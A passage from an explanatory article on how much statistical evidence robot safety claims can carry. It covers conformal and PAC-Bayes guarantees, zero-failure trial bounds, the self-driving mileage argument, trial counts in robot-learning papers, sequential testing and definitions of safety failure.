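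For the arm, this gives Beta(46, 5), with a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of about 0.04. One lab could easily get a threshold that holds in 94% of future trials, and another could get one that holds in 86%. Both would have followed the procedure correctly and could report a 90% guarantee. The table shows how often a lab with a 10% target would get a true error rate above 10%, 15% or 20%.

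| Calibration trials | Rank used | Chance of error above 10% | Above 15% | Above 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28th | 41% | 15% | 4% |
| 50 | 46th | 43% | 11% | 2% |
| 300 | 271st | 47% | under 1% | under 0.01% |

More data makes large misses rare, but a little under half of all labs still land on the wrong side of the target, because the procedure is designed to meet it only on average.

A lab can protect itself against an unlucky calibration set by using a higher rank. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) chooses the rank so that coverage reaches the target with a stated confidence over the draw of calibration data. For 50 trials, a 10% error target and 95% confidence, the rule gives the 49th-smallest score instead of the 46th. The arm must therefore allow for the second-largest error in the calibration trials instead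 of the fifth-largest. Average coverage has to rise to 96% for the lab to be 95% sure of at least 90% coverage.

The extra conservatism needed for a given confidence level shrinks with more data. With 300 trials and 90% confidence, Cherenson and Panagou use rank 278, compared with 271 in the ordinary procedure. With fewer than 29 trials, no rank gives 95% confidence in a 10% error rate.

This repair works for split conformal prediction, the version in which a lab sets aside trials for calibration. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) credits Vladimir Vovk with a guarantee of this type in 2012 and reports that no comparable finite-sample results were then known for other versions.

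### PAC-Bayes bounds, and a comparison

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". A PAC-Bayes bound limits the error of a learned predictor on new cases, with a stated confidence over the draw of the training data. The researcher starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible predictors that does not depend on the training data. Training turns it into a second distribution, the posterior, from which the robot draws the predictor it uses. With probability at least 1 − δ over training sets of N independent cases,

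expected error ≤ average training error + √[(KL + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N],

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior. The more the training data changes the predictor, the weaker the bound.

The confidence 1 − δ applies to the random draw of the training set, and the expected error is an average over new cases and over predictors drawn from the posterior. A lab can therefore be 95% confident that the bound holds for its own training run, which the ordinary conformal guarantee doesn't offer. But the bound needs a lot of data. At 95% confidence with 50 cases, the square-root term is about 24 percentage points even if KL is zero, so 50 trials could not support a 10% error rate this way. With 10,000 cases, the term falls to about 2 points.

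*Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (Farid, Snyder and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches for failure predictors, which are networks that use a robot's camera images to raise an alarm before its policy fails. The direct comparison used only an artificial one-step problem. The predictor received one random number, a second stayed hidden, and a failure occurred if their sum passed a limit. Conformal prediction met its 5% error target on average over training sets, but many individual predictors missed it.

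Farid and colleagues concluded that a designer using PAC-Bayes can make bad predictors as rare as desired by lowering δ, but that doing so with conformal prediction is "non-trivial". This overstates the difference for split conformal prediction, where a designer can achieve the same thing by choosing a higher rank. A separate advantage of PAC-Bayes is that a designer can use the same data to train the predictor and certify it.

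The robot experiments used only PAC-Bayes. In one, a small drone picked a flight path around obstacles, and any collision counted as a failure. The team used 10,000 simulated environments to train the prior and another 10,000 to train the posterior and compute the bound. When an alarm stopped the real drone, the researchers repeated the trial without the predictor to see whether the drone would have crashed. In the other experiment, an arm had to lift a mug, and a trial counted as a failure if the arm did not lift the mug or pressed on it with more than 20 newtons before grasping it. The team used 5,000 environments for the prior and another 5,000 for the posterior and the bound.

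| Task | Policy's failure rate (simulation) | Bound on wrong predictions | Wrong predictions in simulation | Wrong predictions on hardware | Missed failures on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, random obstacles | 25% | 12.8% | 10.1% | 1 of 15 | 0 |
| Drone, hidden obstacles | 51% | 15.4% | 12.5% | 2 of 15 | 0 |
| Arm, best policy | 12% | 8.7% | 5.8% | 2 of 30 | 0 |
| Arm, middle policy | 22% | 13.0% | 10.1% | 4 of 30 | 1 |
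| Arm, worst policy | 47–49% | 14.2% | 11.8% | 4 of 30 | 1 |

In simulation, the bounds held in all five settings and were only about three percentage points above the measured error, which is close for a bound on a neural network. The hardware results are harder to interpret. The arm's middle policy had an error rate of 13.3%, slightly above its bound, and Farid and colleagues suggest that the small number of trials and differences between simulated and real camera images may explain this. The theorem covers new environments from the same distribution as the training data, which here came from a simulator. Applying it to real mugs requires real data or an argument that the simulator matches reality.

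A predictor can also satisfy a bound on wrong predictions while missing every failure. If a policy fails in 5% of runs, a predictor that never raises an alarm is wrong only 5% of the time. In the artificial problem, the predictor with the lowest error rate never raises an alarm when at least 87.5% of cases are successes. Farid and colleagues therefore derived a second bound that limits missed failures and false alarms separately. It depends on how many failures the training data contains, and they acknowledge that a policy with a 99.9% success rate might need a very large number of training runs. For a finished policy, a lab can also bound the failure rate directly by counting failures in new trials.

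### When new trials differ from the old ones

Both conformal prediction and PAC-Bayes assume that the robot will meet the same mix of cases as in the data. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) works out what happens to a conformal guarantee when the mix is different.

One method gives a robot a warning system. A person watches runs of a policy and stops any that look unsafe, and the software stores the robot's state at each stop. Later, the system raises an alarm whenever the robot comes within a threshold distance of a stored state, under a chosen measure of similarity. Conformal prediction sets the threshold. The guarantee is that the system will miss at most a fraction ε of future runs that become unsafe, on average over the data it might have collected. It doesn't limit false alarms, so a system that always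 raised an alarm would also satisfy it.

Suppose the unsafe states that the robot reaches after deployment follow a different distribution from the stored ones. Feldman and colleagues measure the difference by total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. At distance d, with N stored states, the limit on the miss rate rises from ε to

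ε + (N/(N + 1)) × (2d − d²).

The inequality sign in their theorem is reversed, but the proof gives this direction. With ε = 10%, N = 25 and d = 0.1, the limit becomes 28.3%, and it approaches 29% for large N.

A distance of 0.1 is easy to reach. Suppose somebody puts a lamp in the room, and one in ten of the drone's future failures is a crash into the lamp. If the system misses all of these and 10% of the others, its overall miss rate is 19%. The formula is looser than it needs to be. The alarm region is fixed before the new flight, and at distance 0.1 the probability of landing in any fixed region can change by at most 10 percentage points, so the miss rate can't exceed 20%, which is still double the original limit. A lab also can't calculate d from its old data alone, because d depends on the new conditions.

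In practice, the stored data needs to contain the kinds of failure that occur later. Feldman and colleagues tested this in simulation by changing how often a drone started on each side of a room with obstacles. When no stored failure came from one side, the miss rate rose far above its 5% target as more flights started on that side. When a quarter of the stored failures came from that side, the miss rate stayed near 5% for every mix of starting sides they tried.

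A robot can also cause the shift by responding to its own warnings. In simulation, the original drone policy collided in 52% of flights. Forbidding the drone to enter the alarm region reduced this only to 32%, because the drone then crashed outside the region, mostly at the corners of obstacles. Switching to an earlier safe flight path after an alarm reduced it to 14%. Each figure comes from 50 flights. The theorem limits missed alarms only under the original policy, so Feldman and colleagues claim only a "heuristic safety guarantee" for the modified policy. The heuristic multiplies ε by the original failure rate, which gives about 5% here. In a larger set of simulations, the modified policy came close to the heuristic rate.

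Their hardware tests used this modified policy, so they do not test the theorem. One of the researchers watched 100 simulated flights around a table, a ladder and a gate, and judged 52 unsafe. The team set ε to 9.6%, aiming for 5% unsafe flights after the modification. They then flew a real quadcopter 30 times, five times for each of six start and goal pairs. They report that the drone flew higher above the table and did not go through the ladder, but they give no count of unsafe flights. At a true rate of 5%, 30 flights would include one or two unsafe ones on average. The team compared the real flights with simulated flights of the original policy. The system's danger score mostly stayed below the alarm threshold but sometimes crossed it, which the team suggests may be due to differences between the simulated and the real drone.

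### When people react to the robot

When a robot operates among people or other robots, changing its behaviour changes theirs. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a car and a pedestrian. Suppose a lab drives the car slowly, records how far pedestrians stray from their predicted paths, and calculates a safety radius. The planner uses the radius to find a faster route. But pedestrians react differently to a fast car, so the old and new trials are not exchangeable, and the 90% guarantee no longer applies. New trials with the faster car give a new radius, which leads to another route and another change in the pedestrians' behaviour.

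Their solution, a form of adversarially robust conformal prediction, adds a margin for the reaction. The lab starts with a radius large enough to be safe and improves the policy in rounds. In each round it runs the current policy, computes a conformal radius q with high confidence over the calibration data, and plans the next policy with the radius

q + β × (largest change in the car's commands between the two policies).

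β limits how far a change in the commands can move the pedestrian. A small policy change needs only a small margin, so the car can gradually become less cautious and keep the guarantee throughout.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues simulated the car and pedestrian with 1,000 runs per round and a coverage target of 90%. Their method settled at a radius of about 0.78 in the simulation's units of distance and met the target. Two methods that calibrated only on early data used a radius of about 0.54, and their coverage fell to near zero. A third method recalibrated every round but left out the margin. Its coverage also fell to near zero at first, then recovered once the policy stopped changing. The car had to stay 0.8 plus the radius away from the pedestrian's predicted path, so the valid guarantee required about 18% more distance than the radius of 0.54 did.

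Low coverage means that the pedestrian left the predicted zone, not necessarily that there was a collision. In a second simulation, a drone flew among five others, and every method avoided collisions in all runs, with or without the margin. The other drones had learned to avoid collisions themselves and hardly changed their behaviour when the first drone changed its policy. In this simulation, the robust method's radius was large only in the early rounds. It started at 8 m, was still 3.8 m after one update, and ended near 1 m, below the 1.3 m of the methods that calibrated once.

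Cherenson and Panagou combine the margin for reactions with the higher rank in simulations of robot teams. Robots on the same mission affect one another, so each mission counts as one trial, and 300 missions with three drones each give 300 calibration scores, not 900. In one task, ground vehicles and drones moved in formation past obstacles. Coverage stayed above the 90% target with the margin, but without it, coverage fell below the target after the first update and fewer robots avoided collisions. The user also chooses how many robots may exceed their error limits in a mission that still counts as successful. In this task, the guarantee could hold even if one of the three ground vehicles exceeded its limits in every mission.

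The combined method can be more cautious than necessary. In another task, six drones of two types carried a load together. The coverage target was 90% for each type, but actual coverage was 99.9% for one and 96.1% for the other.

These margins are valid only if β, or its equivalent for a team, is a true upper limit on how strongly others react. The braking robot's guarantee depended on brakes that an engineer can test. In the pedestrian simulation, the researchers could calculate a limit because they wrote the formula that pushes the pedestrian away from the car. On a real street, a lab would have to estimate β by watching people. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues allow for such an estimate, but their proof assumes that β is the true limit.

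## How many trials stand behind a safety claim, and what can they show?

A lab without a theorem or a calibrated threshold can still bound its robot's failure rate by counting trials, but it needs far more of them than most readers would guess. The invented claim of an arm with no collisions in 20 hardware trials shows why.

### From a clean record to a bound

If the arm collides in a fraction p of trials, the probability that it completes n independent trials without a collision is (1 − p)^n. With a 30% collision rate, it would complete 20 clean trials less than once in a thousand attempts, so a reader who sees 20 clean trials can safely rule out that rate. With a 5% rate, it would do so 36% of the time, so 5% is still quite possible.

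By convention, the line lies at the value of p for which a clean record has a probability of exactly 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 20 trials this is 13.9%. The arm's perfect record is therefore compatible with a collision in every seventh trial.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate, 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
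| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Beyond about 30 trials, 3 divided by n is close enough to the bound for mental arithmetic. The 95% means that a lab applying the rule to many robots will state a bound that is too low at most 5% of the time. It isn't the probability that this arm's collision rate is below 13.9%, which would also depend on what people knew about the arm beforehand.

Papers can use different conventions to calculate these bounds. *Physical AI* gives a lower bound of 83.2% on the success rate after 20 successes in 20 trials, so the failure rate could be as high as 16.8%. This figure comes from a two-sided 95% interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side, so it differs from a one-sided 95% bound on the same data.

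A single failure raises the bound considerably. One collision in 20 trials gives 21.6%, and one in 50 gives 9.1%. A lab may therefore be tempted to blame the collision on a loose cable and leave it out, but then the bound it calculates from the remaining trials is no longer valid.

For a machine that works all day, the failure rates that matter are much lower than these. An arm that makes 1,000 picks a day and fails in one pick per 1,000 will hit something about once a day. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below even this level takes 2,995 trials without a collision, or about 50 hours at one minute per trial without resets. If one collision occurs, the total rises to about 4,740 trials. A good arm can also fail the test. An arm with half the permitted failure rate has only a 22% chance of completing all 2,995 trials without a collision, and an arm with a tenth of the permitted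 rate has a 74% chance.

Many papers make a comparative claim instead, that a new method is safer than an old one. If the two failure rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of trials needed for each policy is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate (1.96 in the formula) and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (0.84) needs about 385 trials per policy to tell a 50% failure rate from a 60% one. Telling 1% from 2% takes about 2,300 trials per policy, although the second policy fails twice as often, and telling 0.1% from 0.2% takes about 23,500. If a lab runs 50 trials each of policies with 1% and 2% failure rates, there is a 22% chance that neither fails and an 18% chance that the safer one fails more often.

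### The same arithmetic on the road

The best-known version of this problem concerns self-driving cars. In 2013, 32,719 people died on US roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, worked out how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they do at least as well. They used the formula above, solved for n:

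n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R),

where C is the confidence and R is the probability of getting through one mile without a death. At 95% confidence, the cars would need 275 million miles without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years.

That is the minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. To estimate a death rate similar to that of human drivers to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years and involve about 96 deaths. If the cars were in fact 20% safer than human drivers, the fleet would need to drive 11 billion miles, over about 500 years, to have an 80% chance of showing that they were safer at all. With 5 billion miles, the chance would be only 50%.

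Google's self-driving cars drove about 1.3 million miles autonomously between 2009 and 2015, with 11 crashes and no deaths. By the zero-failure formula, those miles rule out only death rates above about 230 per 100 million miles, roughly 210 times the rate for human drivers. Testing for more frequent events takes far less driving. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, and a fleet of 100 cars could show that its rate is no higher by driving 3.9 million miles without an injury, which would take two months. A driving record can therefore provide good evidence about minor crashes but almost none about deaths.

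Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" and will need other methods, such as simulation and tests of particular scenarios. They consider their figures optimistic, partly because their benchmark, the death rate for human drivers, changes over time. That rate was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994.

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message on a system-safety mailing list, objects that the calculation ignores everything known about a car except its mileage. It argues that nobody would develop a vehicle without taking many precautions first, and describes a way to estimate how much the driving adds to the confidence engineers already had. According to the message, strong claims are still hard to prove, because confidence after safe operation depends heavily on the confidence beforehand.

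The objection applies to robot arms too. Suppose an engineer has a proof that an arm cannot collide and is 90% sure that its assumptions hold. If the arm would collide in 20% of trials when the assumptions fail, 20 clean trials cut the engineer's doubt about them from 10% to about 0.1%. If it would collide in only 1% of trials, the same 20 trials cut the doubt only to 8.3%. A short test is therefore a good way to find a gross error in a safety argument, such as a reversed sign in the controller. But if the error rarely causes a collision, confidence has to come almost entirely from the argument.

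### How many trials papers run

In *PhAIL*, a benchmark for vision-language-action models on a physical arm, Arkhangelskiy (2026) surveyed 13 papers on such models from 2023 to 2025. The papers usually reported 10 to 20 trials per condition, meaning one policy on one task in one setting. None gave confidence intervals or tested whether the differences between policies could be due to chance. The paper on RT-2, a Google model, reports about 6,000 trials in total, but only about 10 to 15 per task. A paper on a mobile two-armed robot reports 20 trials for most tasks and five for cooking shrimp.

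The counts are similar for robot hands with several fingers. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, reviewed 113 papers and found that 89 had tested a physical robot. Nineteen of these don't state how many trials they ran, so a reader can't calculate an interval from their percentages. Another 39 state the number of trials per condition, most often 10, with a median of 15. The rest give only a grand total or a number whose basis is unclear. Abuelsamen treats the counts of papers that report trial numbers as lower bounds, since a reviewer can miss a number that a paper states. Papers from 2025 onwards report their trial counts slightly more often than earlier ones, but the reported counts are no larger.

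Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) complain in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* that papers commonly report a success rate with little or no information about the number of runs, the starting conditions or what counted as success. The number of runs matters because a 70% success rate over 10 trials has a 95% confidence interval from 40% to 89%, so the policy could be mediocre or good.

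All these surveys count trials of *task success*. We found no comparable count for papers that claim safety, although one may exist. Taekyung Kim's figure of ten to a hundred trials for a typical safety demonstration is an expert's remark, not a survey result. The quadcopter that flew 30 times with a conformal warning system falls within that range. The system was designed for a 5% rate of unsafe flights, but even 30 safe flights out of 30 would have shown only that the rate was below 9.5%, with 95% confidence. Showing that it was below 5% with the same confidence would take 59 flights, all of them safe.

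Running few trials weakens claims about safety more than claims about success. If one policy succeeds in 9 of 10 trials and another in 1 of 10, the first is almost certainly better at the task. But a policy that has no collisions in 10 trials may still have a true collision rate of 25%.

The TRI LBM Team at the Toyota Research Institute ran a more careful test in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) to find out whether training one policy on many tasks first makes it better at each individual task. The team ran 50 physical trials and, with a few exceptions caused by missing data, 200 simulated trials for every combination of task, policy and condition. The reported results are based on about 1,800 physical trials.

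For each small group of physical trials, an operator arranged the objects to match a reference image overlaid on the camera view, then ran every policy once from that arrangement, restoring it after each run. The policies ran in random order and the operator didn't know which one was running, so changes in lighting and the operator's hopes couldn't systematically favour one policy. Other people then rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 physical trials, including some from earlier rounds, and disagreed with the original verdict on success in 2.3% of the trials they rechecked.

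A 2.3% error in the labels hardly affects a comparison between success rates of 40% and 60%, but it would matter a great deal in a safety study. If the true failure rate is 1%, labeling mistakes could outnumber the failures.

The TRI LBM Team also made its tasks hard, aiming for success rates around 50%, because policies are easier to compare when they neither always succeed nor always fail. A lab that wants to know how often its arm hits people in normal use can't adjust the difficulty this way, because staging harder situations would measure the failure rate in those situations instead. If all 50 physical trials in one of the team's conditions had been free of collisions, the upper bound on the collision rate for that condition would still have been 5.8%.

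*PhAIL* does record one quantity closer to safety, which is how often the operator stopped the robot. For a policy called ACT, its main results give a rate of 2.0% (three stops in 151 episodes), while its appendix gives 0%. Three stops would put the upper bound on the true rate at about 5%, and none would put it at 2%. A discrepancy of three events would barely change a success rate, but here it more than doubles the bound. The paper doesn't explain the difference, and the rates for another policy, SmolVLA, also differ, at 18.6% in the main results and 12.2% in the appendix.

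### Trials that repeat one another

Every calculation so far has assumed that trials are independent, but laboratory trials rarely are. *Physical AI* points out that they can be correlated because they share a setup or an operator. They often share objects too, and they nearly always share the training run that produced the policy.

When all trials share one setup, the result can depend heavily on that setup. In *PhAIL*, the robot moved objects from one container to another, with the external camera on either the left or the right. The policy GR00T completed 57.8% of its work when the camera was on the same side as the target container and 35.6% when it was on the opposite side, where the other container partly blocked the view. A thousand trials with the camera in one position could give a very precise estimate of only one of these figures.

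Repeating the same starting positions can also limit what trials reveal. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) reports 50 trials of each policy on folding a towel, ten from each of five starting arrangements. If a policy fails only when the towel lies in a way that none of the five arrangements includes, the repeats can't reveal the problem.

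Statisticians describe the loss with a design effect, which is the factor by which correlation reduces the useful number of observations. For groups of m observations with a correlation of ρ within each group, it is

D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

An episode in *PhAIL* contains about 4.4 successful placements on average, and the correlation ρ between their completion times is around 0.7. The design effect D is therefore a little over 3, so the 4.4 placements provide as much information as fewer than 1.5 independent ones. If the completion times within each episode were identical, ρ would be 1, and each episode would count as one observation however many objects the robot moved.

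Arkhangelskiy handles this with a bootstrap over whole episodes. A bootstrap repeatedly draws new data sets from the original, allowing the same item to appear more than once, and recalculates the result each time. The spread of the results indicates the uncertainty. Drawing individual placements instead of whole episodes would treat near-copies as new information and make the interval too narrow.

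The right sampling unit depends on the claim. When a paper claims that its policy can handle unseen objects, Abuelsamen recommends resampling objects, not trials, and calculates that estimating the success rate on unseen objects to within 10 percentage points takes 93 objects. Forty of the 113 papers state how many unseen objects they tested, and half of those papers used ten or fewer.

The bootstrap does not work when there are no failures, because every resampled data set also has none and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. The zero-failure formula still works if n is the number of independent units. Suppose a lab trains a policy three times and tests each version on the same 10 objects, with five trials per object, all in one room, and records no collisions in the 150 trials.

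| What the claim covers | Independent units | Upper bound, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Further trials of the same kind, if all were independent | 150 trials | 2.0% |
| Other objects | 10 objects | 25.9% |
| Other training runs of the same method | 3 runs | 63.2% |
| Other rooms | 1 room | 95% |

The first row gives an upper limit on the share of trials with a collision. The other rows give upper limits on the share of objects, training runs or rooms in which a test of the same size would produce at least one collision, although the bottom row is effectively uninformative. These limits also require the lab to have drawn its objects, runs and rooms at random from the ones it wants to make claims about, but it probably used whatever was available.

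The row on training runs matters for a paper that recommends a *method*, because readers will train their own policies with it, but someone installing one particular trained policy can ignore it. The intervals in Toyota's study describe individual trained policies, and the TRI LBM Team state that these intervals exclude the randomness of training. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025), a survey of robots that push, insert and grasp, warns that reporting a single run, or only the best one, can hide unsafe ways of failing. It recommends reporting how results vary across repeated runs, along with the number and severity of violations.

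*SEVI* (2026), which presents a method for safer reinforcement learning on physical robots, follows this advice for a task in which an arm inserts a USB plug. It trained each method three times, for three hours per session, and counted unsafe events throughout. It then tested each final policy in 50 trials. Its method had 57.1% fewer unsafe events than the earlier method SQRL. Repeating the training makes it less likely that one lucky session produced the result, which 150 test trials after a single session could not have done. Three sessions are still few, so the spread between them only roughly indicates how much a fourth might differ.

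Arkhangelskiy considers blind, randomised testing the most valuable part of the *PhAIL* protocol, because it stops a moved camera or a tired operator from favouring one policy. But it does not correct for a camera position that suits every policy, which would raise all their scores and leave their failure rates in other setups unknown.

### Stopping early

Running 3,000 trials on a physical robot is impractical because someone has to reset the scene after each one and large models respond slowly. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to learn more from each trial, mostly to compare how well policies do their tasks.

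A lab can run fewer trials by stopping as soon as the answer is clear, but this requires a sequential test, which accounts for repeated checks in advance. With an ordinary statistical test, checking the results after every trial and stopping at the first significant difference raises the false-alarm rate above the stated 5%, because each check is another opportunity for a chance difference to appear significant.

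Snyder and colleagues designed a sequential test called STEP. The lab first sets a maximum number of trials and an acceptable false-alarm rate. STEP then calculates whether the lab should stop or continue for every possible pair of scores after each trial, spreading the permitted risk of a false alarm over the whole plan. Snyder and colleagues report that STEP needs up to 32% fewer trials than the best earlier sequential tests.

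| Comparison | Success rates | Trials run per policy or setting | Trials STEP needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning up a spill, unfamiliar and familiar objects | 28% and 80% | 50 | 8–13 |
| Folding a towel, two stages of training | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19–23 |
| Putting a carrot on a plate, two settings | 59% and 68% | 100 | No decision |
| Stacking cubes in simulation, two policies | 0% and 3% | 500 | 225 |

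The ranges come from different limits on the total number of trials. For the large differences, more than half of the trials were unnecessary. For the carrot, the test was still inconclusive between 59% and 68% after 100 trials in each setting, which is more useful than a confident ranking based on noise.

The last row is the most relevant to safety. If success and failure are swapped, it compares a policy that never fails with one that fails in 3% of trials. Even the most efficient practical test in the study needed 225 trials of each policy, under a stricter false-alarm limit of 1%. The two earlier sequential tests needed 329 and 417.

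A second way to reduce the number of trials is to replace the yes-or-no result with a graded score. A robot that drops an apple just short of the bin has done better than one that never moved, but yes-or-no scoring counts both as failures. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) reanalysed data from the Toyota study in *Beyond Binary Success*, using the six to eight levels of partial credit that each task had. The fixed plan for one set of comparisons required 500 physical trials. Sequential tests needed 16% to 25% fewer trials with yes-or-no results and about 45% fewer with graded scores. In simulation, the reductions were about 25% to 35% with yes-or-no results and 70% with graded scores. For slicing an apple, the yes-or-no tests reached no decision after 50 trials of each policy, while the graded test reached one after 29.

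*AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) also saves trials by ranking several policies at once and giving more trials to those that are hard to separate. It requires up to 50% fewer physical trials than existing rigorous methods. Arkhangelskiy compares the full distribution of completion times and can distinguish some similar policies with 25 to 30 episodes per object. He estimates that a yes-or-no test would need 600 to 1,500 to detect a difference of five percentage points, but cautions that the ratio depends on the test he chose for comparison. His test also shows only that two policies differ, not which is faster. The ranking can depend on how speed is measured, since the ACT policy came first by one reasonable measure and third by another.

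Most of these savings disappear when failures are rare, and the test in *Beyond Binary Success* makes it easy to work out why. It keeps a running total of evidence that a new policy is better than an old one. The total X starts at 1, and after each pair of trials the test multiplies it by

1 + ξ(r_new − r_old),

where each r is a score between 0 and 1, and ξ is a stake, also between 0 and 1, which the test chooses before it learns the scores. If the new policy is no better than the old one, X has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The lab can therefore check after every pair and stop when X gets there.

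Suppose r is 1 for a safe trial and 0 for a collision, and the old policy collides in 2% of trials and the new one in 1%. In about 97% of pairs neither policy collides, so X does not change. A pair can at most double X, so reaching 20 takes at least five pairs in which only the old policy collides. Such pairs occur about 2% of the time, so this takes around 250 pairs on average even if every one of them doubles X. In practice it takes many more, because doubling X requires staking the maximum, and a lab that always did so would lose everything the first time only the new policy collided.

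Early stopping cannot shorten the test of a single policy that never fails. Suppose a test required only 2,000 trials without a failure to conclude that an arm's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. An arm with a rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would pass that test 13.5% of the time, well above the permitted 5%. Any valid test needs the full 2,995 trials to support the claim, and can stop early only when there have already been too many collisions to support it.

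Graded scores, such as the smallest distance to an obstacle or the largest force, provide a measurement in every trial, even when nothing goes wrong. A lab could often tell which of two arms has the larger average clearance within a few dozen trials, but that arm may also collide more often. Suppose one arm keeps 10 cm away from obstacles in 98% of trials and hits something in the other 2%, while a second arm always keeps exactly 5 cm away. The first arm has the larger average clearance, at 9.8 cm, although it is the only one that ever collides.

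## What counts as a safety failure?

Suppose a lab tests a robot arm in a kitchen for 50 trials and keeps a log. The arm never touches a person. In one trial it presses on a cupboard door harder than the lab's force limit, in four others it damages an object, and in another seven the operator stops it.

| What the lab counts as a failure | Failed trials | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with a person | 0 of 50 | 0% |
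| The above, or excess force | 1 of 50 | 2% |
| The above, or a damaged object | 5 of 50 | 10% |
| The above, or an operator stop | 12 of 50 | 24% |

All four rates are correct, and a paper could report any of them in its abstract. The 0% also depends on whether a person was ever within the arm's reach. If the operator stood behind a screen throughout, contact was impossible, so the 50 trials provide no evidence about it.

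### What each definition misses

Collisions are the most familiar failure, but a robot can do damage without one. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu et al., 2026) describes a robot that has to move a desk lamp whose cord has caught on the handle of a glass pitcher. The arm can follow a collision-free path and still drag the pitcher off the table. Other common definitions of failure also miss some harmful runs, and most of them count some harmless runs as failures.

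| Failure event | A harmful run it misses | A harmless run it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | The lamp's cord pulls the pitcher off the table | The arm brushes a curtain |
| Force or pressure above a limit | The arm gently hands a toddler a knife | The arm pushes hard on a stiff drawer |
| Fall of a walking robot | The robot stays upright and treads on a cat | The robot tips over onto a mat |
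| Accumulated cost above a budget | A severe impact lasts one time step | The robot leans on a cushion for many steps |
| Operator intervention | The operator is looking away | A nervous operator interrupts a good run |
| Emergency stop | The harm happens before anyone can press the button | A loose cable triggers the stop |
| Damage to objects | The arm bruises a hand and breaks nothing | A cracked cup finally comes apart |
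| Carrying out a hazardous instruction | The robot scalds someone while making tea as asked | The robot "stabs" a foam dummy |

An accumulated cost depends on how the benchmark scores each event. By default, Safety Gym adds one unit for every time step in which the agent violates a constraint, so a light touch counts as much as a hard one. In their main experiments, Ray and colleagues set the limit at 25 units per 1,000-step episode, so an agent could violate a constraint in 2.5% of time steps, on average, and still meet the limit.

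### Runs that someone stopped

Operators stop a trial when they expect harm, but nobody knows what the arm would have done next. Without an operator, the rate of contact with a person could have been anywhere from 0%, if the arm would have touched no one in the seven stopped trials, to 14%, if it would have touched someone in all of them. For damaged objects, the range is 8% to 22%.

A lab could leave out the stopped runs and report four damaged objects in 43 trials, or 9.3%. That assumes the stopped runs would have gone like the others, which is unlikely because the operator presumably stopped them when they looked dangerous. The operator stops in *PhAIL* are ambiguous in the same way.

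A jumpier operator would have recorded more stops and perhaps fewer broken cups, with exactly the same policy.

A lab can narrow the range by recording why the operator stopped each run and then repeating the run without the intervention, using a mannequin or a plastic cup where necessary. Farid and colleagues repeated their stopped drone flights this way. A repeat never reproduces the original run exactly, but it is better evidence than guessing what would have happened.

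### When failures happen, and how bad they are

Suppose one method breaks 60 cups while the arm is learning and none in 50 test trials afterwards. Another breaks five cups during learning and one in the same number of test trials. The first looks slightly better in the test, but a difference of one cup in 50 trials is too small to separate the two methods. Overall, the first has broken ten times as many cups.

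Which figure matters depends on who has to deal with the failures. Someone who installs the finished policy can ignore the 60 cups broken in training, but someone who trains their own arm has to deal with that breakage. If the training took place in simulation, no real cups were broken. If the robot keeps learning in a customer's kitchen, failures during training are also failures in use.

Failure rates also leave out severity. The four damaged objects in the log could be four chipped mugs, or three chipped mugs and a pan of burning oil. Combining such events into one score requires weights, and the choice of weights can change which robot ranks as safer. Suppose a chipped mug counts as 1 and a broken finger as 1,000. An arm that chips a mug in every fifth trial scores 0.2 per trial, while an arm that breaks a finger once in 10,000 trials scores 0.1 and appears safer. If a broken finger counts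 as 10,000 instead, the second arm scores 1.0 and appears less safe. Reporting counts for each level of severity lets readers apply their own weights.

### Force limits in industrial standards

Industrial standards define excessive force in much more detail than research papers usually do. ISO/TS 15066, the International Organization for Standardization's 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people, sets limits for 29 places on the body. Its pressure limits come from a study of when adult volunteers began to feel pain. The force limit is 140 newtons for the chest or the hand, about the weight of 14 kg, and 65 newtons for the face.

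These figures apply when the robot clamps a body part against something. The specification doubles most of the limits for a brief impact from which the person can recoil, but not those for the face or skull.

Pressure has limits separate from those for force because a small contact area concentrates the force. A 60-newton push is less than half the force limit for the chest, but if it comes through a bolt head with an area of 0.25 square centimetres, the pressure is 240 newtons per square centimetre, twice the pressure limit for the breastbone.

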